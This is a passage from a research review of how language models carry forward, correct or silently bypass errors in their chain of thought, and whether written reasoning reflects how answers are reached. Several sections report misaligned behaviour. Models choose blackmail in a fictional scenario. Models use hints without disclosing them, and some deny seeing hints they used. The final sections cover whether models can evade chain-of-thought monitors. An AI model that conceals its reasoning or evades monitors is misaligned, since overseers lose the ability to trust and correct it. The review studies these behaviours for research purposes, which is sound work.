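A second experiment reduced the variance only in the text between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21–60% of the second claims from being unsupported. But the selection guaranteed that every second claim in the comparison group was unsupported, so any change that led the model to write a different claim could look beneficial. In the mixed answers, Qwen3-8B followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time, so resampling alone might have replaced many of the selected claims with supported ones. The experiment did not include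 a harmless disturbance for comparison. A more direct test would replace the first false claim with a true one, leave the model unchanged and check the claims that follow.

### Self-conditioning without a change in normalization

None of these experiments compared local with global normalization, but Sinha and colleagues varied the amount of self-conditioning in models that all applied a softmax at every token. Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy, and letting Qwen3 models reason first removed this effect. Applying a softmax at every token is therefore not enough to cause self-conditioning.

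Global normalization would not remove it from the running-sum task either, because the earlier turns are part of the prompt. If the training text contains long runs of mistakes, a whole-sequence model that fits that text well will also give a high probability to another mistake after many earlier ones.

A whole-sequence model could give less probability to an opening that leads to a series of false claims in the same answer, but so could a step-by-step model with an accurate lookahead term.

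## What happens to errors planted in a chain of thought

In the running-sum task, earlier mistakes stopped affecting Qwen3 models once the models reasoned before each answer. But the reasoning can also contain mistakes, and the model then has to continue from them. To study the effect of such mistakes, researchers plant an error in a chain of thought, delete everything after it and let the model continue.

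Suppose a model is checking whether 9677 is prime and has correctly written that 13 × 744 is 9672, which leaves a remainder of 5. A researcher replaces this step with "13 × 745 = 9677, so 13 is a factor". The model may conclude that 9677 is not prime. It may correct the product to 9685 and go on testing factors. Or it may move to the next factor without comment and still conclude that 9677 is prime.

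### Propagation, correction and silent bypass

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) describes three outcomes of planting an error in a chain of thought. In error propagation, the model follows the planted step and gives a wrong answer. In self-correction, it explicitly notes the inconsistency and recovers. In silent bypass, it ignores the planted step and continues with the original correct reasoning.

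The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, and only questions it had answered correctly in three or more written steps. The researchers planted an error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning. In school math problems, they changed a number or swapped an operation, such as addition for subtraction. In other questions, they inserted misleading text, such as a confident wrong answer or a reason to rule out the right option.

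Of the 21,238 labelled continuations, 27.8% carried the error forward, 26.9% corrected it and 45.3% bypassed it silently. The 27.8% figure is the most reliable of the three. A language model did much of the labelling, and two people then labelled a sample of 500. They always agreed with each other on whether the error had been carried forward, and their labels matched the published ones 96.2% of the time.

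The boundary between correction and bypass is much less certain. When Jia and Mu reworded the labelling model's instructions, the share of recoveries it counted as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The human annotators also read many supposed corrections as bypasses, so the true correction rate is probably below 26.9%.

Error propagation varied widely by subject. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, Gemma carried forward 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% of those in "global facts". All the questions had four options, and Jia and Mu planted the same kinds of errors in each subject, so the format cannot explain the difference.

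They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each cell below shows the share of questions the model answered correctly without interference, then the share of planted errors it carried forward.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (academic subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
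| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5%, 3.9% | 74.8%, 22.3% | 57.9%, 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, 12.4% | 40.8%, 62.8% | 40.1%, 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5%, 5.1% | 52.4%, 2.7% | 20.2%, 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on harder tests. A likely reason is that a model can answer an easy question from the prompt alone, so a false step in its reasoning does little harm. On a harder question, it needs the intermediate results it has written down. Lin and colleagues' theory implies that this written text can add computing power, but a model that relies on a written result also inherits any error in it.

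The comparison across tests can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type, because only the GSM8K errors were numerical. Jia and Mu therefore planted numerical errors in a harder task with long arithmetic expressions. Gemma carried forward 64.5% of them, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. The rate varied by at most 4 points across error sizes, from adding one to a number to more than doubling it.

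The paper's statistical model attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. This probably understates how much the error itself matters. In the same arithmetic task, misleading text propagated only 18.6% of the time, so planted errors propagated far more often when they changed a number that the language model later used.

A correct answer to a hard question may also be fragile, so that any disturbance could change it. But continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more of the planted wording than those that bypassed the error, which suggests that the models did adopt the errors. Difficulty probably has a smaller effect than the table suggests, because the automatic scoring marked some correct puzzle answers as wrong. In a random sample, human annotators found propagation in 24% of the puzzle cases, compared with 44% under the published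 labels. They found it in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases.

Early errors persisted more often than late ones. Gemma carried forward 33.5% of the errors planted a quarter of the way through, 27.4% of those at the midpoint and 22.5% of those at three quarters. This is partly because more steps follow an early error and can build on it.

### Recovery in reasoning models

The R1 model in the table was less accurate than Llama on two of the three tests but carried forward far fewer errors on all three, so a model's accuracy does not fully determine its propagation rate. Jia and Mu attribute the R1 model's lower rate to its training in reasoning. However, they planted the errors in the solution it wrote after its thinking stage, when it may already have worked out the answer.

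In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted each model's correct reasoning at five points. Some interruptions inserted errors, such as a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact, while others inserted random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia passage. Each model then continued its own reasoning eight times. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer for nearly all the problems.

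The test favoured recovery because it included only problems that all nine models could solve. In some cases, recovering from noise and planted errors more than tripled the length of the reasoning. As in Jia and Mu's experiment, early interruptions did the most harm.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to help models recover from planted errors. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, the models used fewer of these expressions afterwards and their accuracy fell. Paraphrasing also makes the text less like the models' own writing, so the drop in expressions of doubt may not be the only cause.

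Language models recognize errors more easily than they recover from them. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) finds that large reasoning models almost always recognize an irrelevant thought as unhelpful when asked, but their accuracy drops when the same thought is planted in their own reasoning. With short irrelevant thoughts, the smallest model tested scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

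A right answer after a planted error can also mean that the model ignored its reasoning and solved the problem again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this from correcting the error. One version of the test hides the question when the model writes its final answer, so the model has only the corrupted reasoning to work from.

### Whether a planted error looks foreign

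The main objection to these experiments is that a model may reject a planted error more easily than one of its own, because the planted text is unlike what it would write. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of their planted sentences. If the objection is right, their figures overstate how well models recover from their own mistakes.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) provides some of the best evidence for the objection. The researchers used a fictional scenario in which reasoning models can choose to blackmail someone, and inserted sentences into the reasoning that might deter this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences the researchers wrote barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that exact point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating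 the blackmail entirely.

Authorship alone did not explain the difference. About 28% of the sentences taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs had no effect on the surrounding text, compared with 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of those generated on the spot. A sentence apparently has to fit its context to influence what follows. However, the experiment concerned decisions, and a wrong number in a calculation may be harder to ignore than an expression of doubt.

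Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that models often fail to reject errors that someone else wrote. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then measured how often the model reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, so they recovered little more than a third as often when the error appeared to be their own. Because the error was identical in both cases, missing knowledge cannot explain the difference. This comparison is closer than Zhang and colleagues' fresh-session test, which also replaced the original question with a simpler one. Tsui presents the blind spot as an explanation of snowballed claims.

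The effect looks smaller for errors that the models made themselves. When Tsui presented errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Models may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to spot them or because they didn't look for them. Zhang and colleagues' much higher rejection rates came from direct questions about single claims, most of which were easy to check.

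Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without "Wait" and 79.3% of the time with it. But every question in the test contained an error, so these results do not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

### Restarting from a failed attempt

Researchers can avoid inserting text the model didn't write by restarting it partway through one of its own failed attempts. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports such a test on problems from a mathematics competition. The more of a wrong attempt was kept, from 100 to 1,600 tokens, the less often the model answered correctly. The paper calls this "tunnel vision" and concludes that early tokens lock the model into a bad line of thought. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a drop of nearly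 20% in accuracy when models had to start from the first 15% of a wrong attempt.

These drops do not necessarily show that a model is stuck. Suppose half of a model's openings lead to a right answer 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Then 70% of its failed attempts began with a weak opening. If we restart from the openings of failed attempts, average accuracy is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70%, or 42%. If we restart from the openings of successful attempts, it is 58%. Accuracy falls after failed openings whenever some openings are better than others, even if the model can recover from all of them.

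Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compare restarts from failed and successful attempts in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They tested five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 131 MATH500 questions, chosen because every version sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong. For each question, they kept the first 10% to 90% of one wrong attempt, generated 32 continuations from each cut, and did the same with a correct attempt. The table shows accuracy when they kept the first 30%.

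| Version of the model | From the question alone | After 30% of a wrong attempt | After 30% of a correct attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on easy questions | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Trained on questions of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on failed openings, cut to give about 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Trained on failed openings, cut at the midpoint | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

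Accuracy continued to fall as more of the wrong attempt was kept. But with the first 30% kept, the original model still succeeded 38.3% of the time, so the attempt's early tokens had not determined the outcome.

All the additional training used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. To create the failed openings, Kim and colleagues found 2,147 questions that the original model answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each question, they took one wrong attempt and trained the model to continue from part of it. The version in the second row trained on the same questions but always started from the beginning, so it almost never failed and had little to learn from.

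Training on failed openings reduced both the harm from a bad start and the benefit from a good one. Kim and colleagues describe the smaller benefit as a mild trade-off. In the example above, both changes follow from a narrower gap between good and bad openings. Average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while training on the same questions from the beginning raised it only to 40.7%.

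This comparison is directly relevant to exposure bias because the two versions differed in how often they were trained to continue from the model's own failures. Both used the same architecture, questions and reward, and both applied a softmax at every token. The experiment covered only one small model and mathematics, so it does not show how much a larger model would gain.

### How often the same wrong answer returns

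In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) ran five reasoning models on four science and mathematics benchmarks. They kept the first 75% of each attempt, regenerated the rest and recorded how often the original answer came back. If early errors usually locked a model into a wrong answer, that answer should return whenever the model rewrites only the end of its reasoning.

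Correct answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, 66.0% of correct answers and 22.3% of wrong ones returned on a set of olympiad science problems, compared with 95.5% and 61.7% on a mathematics competition. In 17 of the 20 combinations, fewer than half of the wrong answers returned, so even three quarters of a failed attempt often did not determine the final answer.

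A changed answer may also be wrong, so these rates do not measure recovery. The difference between right and wrong answers need not come from self-correction either. Each problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so two wrong attempts may still disagree.

The difference can improve a vote over several attempts. Suppose there are only two candidate answers and the model gives the right one in a share π of its attempts. Let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers return. An attempt whose answer changes adds equal votes for both candidates, which cancel. The right answer therefore wins, given enough attempts, if the stable right answers outnumber the stable wrong ones:

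π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, or equivalently π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With the rates for olympiad science, the right answer needs to appear in only about 25% of the attempts to win the weighted vote, compared with 50% in an ordinary vote. In the experiments, the weighted vote matched ordinary voting's best accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Reasoning models often solve a problem several times within one chain of thought, which gives them a chance to catch an early error. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (*FoE*, short for "forest of errors", 2026) found that models rarely do so. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the models switched from a right first solution to a wrong one more often than the reverse.

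The reported share of wrong first solutions that stay wrong is 75.4–82.8%, but the totals behind these percentages include cases where the first solution was right and a later one was wrong. Without those cases, the share is 92–99%.

The researchers traced how errors spread by having language models find each error and judge which earlier error, if any, had led to it. An error with no earlier source is the root of a tree, which also contains the errors that descend from it. The first solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote for a 2025 mathematics competition averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, and later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each.

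These links depend on a language model's judgment, but Jiang and colleagues also corrected some errors by hand. When they corrected only a later error in a tree, new errors kept following from the root. Correcting the root greatly slowed the tree's growth, even after other errors had followed from it. Differences in difficulty could also explain why errors cluster in finished texts, so these corrections are stronger evidence than the clustering that one mistake causes others.

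Another experiment tested how Qwen3-8B responded when told that its earlier reasoning contained a mistake. Responses were classed as true corrections, refusals to correct, or fake corrections, in which the model edits the text but continues to reason from the original mistake. During the first solution, 67.1% of responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake, 31.1% were refusals, and fewer than 5% were true corrections. By then the model had written much more text that depended on the mistake, so a true correction would have required it to redo that work as well as change the original statement.

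### Training models to take back a step

Zhang and colleagues suggested that models rarely retract false claims because finished texts seldom contain retractions. Tsui found a similar pattern by counting words such as "Wait" and "However" in training datasets. The median example had none in typical datasets of instructions and answers, while the medians in two collections of text from reasoning models were 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning, which reduced the model's blind spot by 76.0%.

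Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already tested this idea in a more controlled setting. They trained models from scratch on problems and solutions that a program had generated to resemble school mathematics. Most mistakes occurred when a model named the next quantity to compute before computing everything that quantity depended on, and the model could not erase the name after writing it.

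The mistake was often detectable in the models' internal activity at this point. A simple classifier using this activity determined with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. It detected about 60% of cases in which a model had just named the wrong quantity. Ye and colleagues used the classifier to send the model back to the end of the previous sentence to try again, but this raised accuracy on one set of hard problems only from 78% to 80%. Beam search with up to 32 partial answers did not noticeably help.

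Changing the training data worked much better. Ye and colleagues inserted wrong quantities into the solutions, each followed by a "go back" marker and another attempt. With the same amount of training text, accuracy on those problems rose from 78% to about 95%. The best results came from data in which each step had a 50% chance of starting with a mistake. The models did not learn to make mistakes at that rate. After training on data with a 20% rate, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

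The models still used ordinary next-token training and a softmax at every step, so in this setting the failure to recover came mainly from the training data. A better search through the original model's probabilities could not substitute for training on examples of revision.

It is less clear how late in training a model can learn to correct errors. When Ye and colleagues first trained on error-free solutions and then fine-tuned a small number of added parameters on the corrections, accuracy improved little. Fine-tuning the whole network worked, but it took as much computation as the original training. Tsui succeeded with a small number of added parameters, perhaps because Llama had already learned from varied text that includes some corrections.

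Real language models also seem to register more errors than they correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the internal activity of models as they reasoned. Given one correct and one wrong chain of thought, the classifier scored the correct one higher 95% of the time. The models' own confidence ratings averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning. The classifier ranked 79% of pairs correctly after just the first step, so part of the signal may reflect how hard the question is. The researchers could not use the signal to correct the errors.

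Reinforcement learning can teach recovery without examples of corrections, because it rewards any continuation that reaches the right answer. Kim and colleagues restarted training from failed openings, and other researchers have tried a wider range of the model's earlier reasoning. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) reports that one programming score rose from 48.58 to 52.19 when the model used this earlier text as context but did not learn to reproduce it.

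Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, argue instead that a model that writes one token at a time cannot undo an early mistake, so the mistake grows until the reasoning collapses. Their method divides the reasoning into segments, measures the model's uncertainty in each, and erases and rewrites the most uncertain segments during reinforcement learning. On a 2025 mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.3%, compared with 38.2% for the best of four other reinforcement learning methods. On the 2026 edition, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.3%, compared with 50.8% for the best alternative.

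The gains suggest that erasing uncertain text can help, but they do not establish the "curse". Wang and colleagues measure early mistakes by how much less probable the chosen token was than the most probable one. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so by this definition it never makes a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues used it to collect GPT-4's false factorizations.

An ordinary language model cannot delete a token, but it can write that an earlier step was wrong and stop relying on it. Its softmax covers the whole vocabulary each time it generates a token, so it can always produce "Wait", and training can make that word probable after an error. A tagger with label bias cannot recover this way when its current state has only one outgoing transition.

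## Whether written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

A planted error can only mislead a model that uses what it has written. Gemma bypassed almost half of Jia and Mu's planted errors without mentioning them, so its written steps often did not determine the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, where a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without comment. Such reasoning is unfaithful because it does not reflect what determined the answer.

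A model can end up defending a wrong answer in two ways. In written commitment, the model writes an early token such as "No" and then generates support for it. In internal commitment, the network's activity favours an answer before the model writes any reasoning, and the reasoning justifies that answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for text that rationalizes a predetermined answer.

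The theory that generating text step by step forces a model to commit fits only written commitment. In internal commitment, the network favours an answer while processing the prompt, before it has chosen any token. A whole-sequence model could do the same and then give high scores to texts that support the answer. Written and internal commitment can occur together, as they probably did in GPT-4's answer about 9677.

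### Answering first or reasoning first

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse models perform when they answer before reasoning. In each of the 1,000 problems, the model must find several numbers hidden in a long passage and compute the result of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. They compared the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B with the diffusion model LLaDA. They ran LLaDA both in its usual order, with the most confident tokens first, and from left to right.

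| Model | Accuracy, reasoning first | Accuracy, answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% |
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |

Qwen lost 62 points because it wrote its reasoning too late to affect the answer. LLaDA can generate its reasoning before the answer even when the answer appears first in the text. It settled on its answers to the simplest sums after about 10 of its 256 steps, and on its answers to the hardest formulas after about 203.

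The two LLaDA rows use the same network and differ only in the order in which it fills in tokens. Filling from left to right lowered LLaDA's score by 10.1 points when the answer came first and by 5.0 points when the reasoning came first, so only about 5 points can be attributed to fixing the answer early. LLaDA's score may also have had less room to fall than Qwen's, since LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems in the answer-first format. These scores show that an answer given before any working is often wrong, but not whether the model defends the mistake in the text that follows.

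The order of answer and reasoning matters much less when a question needs little computation. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports results for models that check factual claims and give both a verdict and a justification. Putting the justification first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% and LLaDA's from 86.2% to 89.0%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. LLaDA settled its verdict within the first few steps in either format. Forcing it to fill in 90% of the reasoning before the verdict lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, so delaying the verdict does not always help.

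*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that in mathematics, delaying the answer gave higher accuracy than delaying part of the reasoning by the same amount in all three diffusion models tested. However, the experiment used a fixed slot for the answer, and this format itself made the models commit earlier.

### When the answer becomes readable

Researchers can look for internal commitment to an answer by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests, cutting the reasoning after each sentence. The reasoning averaged four sentences. It changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

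The low figure is weaker evidence of internal commitment than it seems. On the easiest science test, the model was 96% accurate both with and without reasoning, so its two answers had to match on at least about 92% of questions. They would match this often even if the model relied entirely on its reasoning whenever it had any, because it usually reached the correct answer either way.

Reasoning can also change answers without improving them much. On a test of logical reasoning, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only about one point, yet cutting them short changed the answers more than on any other test except algebra. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues suggest that larger models can more often answer confidently without written steps.

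Reading the network's internal activity gives a more direct measure of timing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They used three methods to predict each model's final answer from the beginning of its reasoning:

- a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity
- forced answering, as in the earlier experiment
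- a monitor, a separate language model that reads the text and reports which answer, if any, it has indicated so far

On MMLU-Redux, a set of academic questions that mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were often right from the start, well before the monitor. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how probe and monitor accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the gap remained on hard questions.

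In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to the easier questions, the probe predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence from start to finish. Stopping the model once the probe reached 95% confidence preserved 97% of its accuracy on these questions and cut token use by 68%. Much of the text after that point was therefore unnecessary for choosing an answer.

Backtracking and sudden realizations occurred 2.0 times per 100 steps in the confident responses and 4.5 times in the others. Expressions of doubt are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but they also appear when the probe detects none.

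An early leaning can still change. In one response about Python, the probe's confidence reached about 90% for an answer that was right only for an older version of the language. The text then turned to the newer version, and both it and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. A gap between probe and monitor also doesn't always mean that the text played no part in reaching the answer, because a model that discusses every option before announcing its choice will produce a gap even if the discussion could have changed that choice.

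### Whether an early answer controls the text

If a probe can read an answer early, the activity it reads might cause the final answer or merely accompany it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to find out which by changing the activity. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of two-choice questions.

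Their probe used the activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They averaged this activity over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = average activity before "yes" − average activity before "no"

The probe's score is how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so chance is 0.5. The score was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers while writing.

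The researchers then added a multiple of w to the activity at every token the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large change in a random perpendicular direction. Before the change, one model correctly called a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw implausible. Afterwards, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

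The Messi example resembles GPT-4's false factorization, but here the model wrote the false premise before its verdict, so there was no written answer to justify. A model can therefore write false support for an answer before committing to it in writing, although artificially changing the model's activity may have produced text that it would not normally write.

The experiment also leaves the causal path uncertain, because the researchers changed the activity at every token, including those that stated the answer, and so may have affected the final choice directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have changed a commitment made before the reasoning. In a further test on one reasoning model, they had some success reading the answer early but little success changing it.

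Written reasoning can also override an early leaning. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, the probe predicted the models' answers before the reasoning began, with a score of at least 0.988 for every model. Yet when the researchers replaced a correct chain of thought with a misleading one, all five models changed their answers more than half the time.

Other experiments also found that detecting a behaviour from a model's internal activity is easier than controlling it. Jia and Mu trained probes to distinguish the cases in which Gemma carried forward a planted error, corrected it or bypassed it. Pushing the activity along a single probe direction did not switch the outcome at any strength they tried. Combining eight directions changed the outcome in about 25% of the cases in which Gemma had carried the error forward. *ChainSearch* (2026) similarly warns that a direction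 that lets a probe detect correctness may not be the best one for changing the model's reasoning.

None of these experiments varied the normalization. Cox and colleagues' early readings show that a model can lean towards an answer before it has applied a softmax to choose its first token, so normalizing next-token probabilities during the answer cannot have caused this. However, training did use local normalization, and only a comparison with a model trained with global normalization could show whether that mattered.

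### Influences that the reasoning omits

An answer can also depend on something in the prompt that the reasoning never mentions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written explanations justified the chosen answers but never mentioned the pattern.

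In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models by giving them hints such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions reasoning models that denied seeing a hint they had evidently used.

Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers traced a model's internal activity on a trigonometry problem. The prompt hinted that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4, then presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. In these experiments, the influence was in the prompt before the model wrote anything, so the misleading text can be explained without assuming that the model was committed to something it had already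 written.

Later results depend heavily on which text researchers examine. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 open reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text followed by an answer for the user. The 10,506 responses that chose the hinted wrong option divided as follows:

| Where the response mentioned the hint | Share |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
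| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who reads only the final answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgments. The share that mentioned the hint only in the thinking text ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. These figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source". A model can use these words without acknowledging a hint, or acknowledge one in other words. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong option without the hint.

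Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer. They hid a wrong answer in the data surrounding each question as a hint. Because a model might choose that answer anyway, they also measured how often it did so without the hint. The rate at which models followed the hint without disclosing it was 3 percentage points above the no-hint rate for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 points above it for GPT-5.5.

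They also tested OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from several stages of training. Hint-following peaked after fine-tuning on written examples, but the model was also most open about it at this stage. It often derived the right answer, then wrote that the hint conflicted with it and that it would follow the hint anyway. The next stage, which trained the model on preferences between responses, reduced hint-following but made the model less open about the hints it still followed. Reinforcement learning then reduced hint-following further but did not restore the openness. All of these versions generate text one token at a time, so training alone can greatly change how much a model discloses.

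*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and Barez and colleagues accept that tests that look for such mentions can overstate unfaithfulness. These tests also measure something different from early commitment. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's reasoning was more likely to be unfaithful when its initial leaning was weak, and that its answer was more likely to be the same with and without reasoning when that leaning was strong.

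### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Misleading reasoning also appears when nobody has planted a hint. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then asked the reverse.

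Asked whether India is south of Argentina, Gemini answered "No" in 198 of 200 attempts, often explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The same reasoning implies that Argentina is south of India, but Gemini answered "No" to that question too in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these responses, it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

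A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, similar questions showed a general bias towards "Yes" or "No", and the less accurate answers went in the direction of that bias. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking stage.

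These models reasoned before giving a verdict, so an opening "Yes" or "No" could not have committed them to an answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also found part of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning started. This is consistent with internal commitment, but they say they have not established the direction of causality. Changing the order of the names might lead a model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer. But differences in recall cannot explain every case, because in a median of 18% of each model's unfaithful pairs, the model switched its argument without changing the facts.

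The researchers also looked for illogical steps in correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. One problem was to find the positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that careful examination had ruled out all larger values. When the researchers asked the same model about this step in a new session, it judged the step invalid.

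The final answer was right, but the step fails the fresh-session test, as GPT-4's factorization did. In this experiment, however, the researchers had already used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode to select illogical steps, which partly explains why the model agreed that they were illogical.

### Problems that need written steps

The main reply to this evidence is that a model cannot settle on an answer in advance if it needs written steps to compute it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, where they distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer the model already has from reasoning that carries out the computation. When the computation is too long for the model to do internally, at least part of it has to appear in the text.

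Dhoot and colleagues tested this by replacing the simple hint with one that the model had to decode, for example by working out an arithmetic expression. For most of the 11 models, undisclosed hint-following fell close to the rate without a hint. GPT-5.5's excess over that rate fell from 38 percentage points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the difficult hints, but almost always disclosed this. The experiment cannot show whether a model that did not follow a difficult hint was unable to decode it or just less likely to use it.

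Difficulty also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately each model decoded a hint with and without written reasoning. When the hint required multiplying large numbers, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44–56 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A problem may therefore require written reasoning from one model but not from another.

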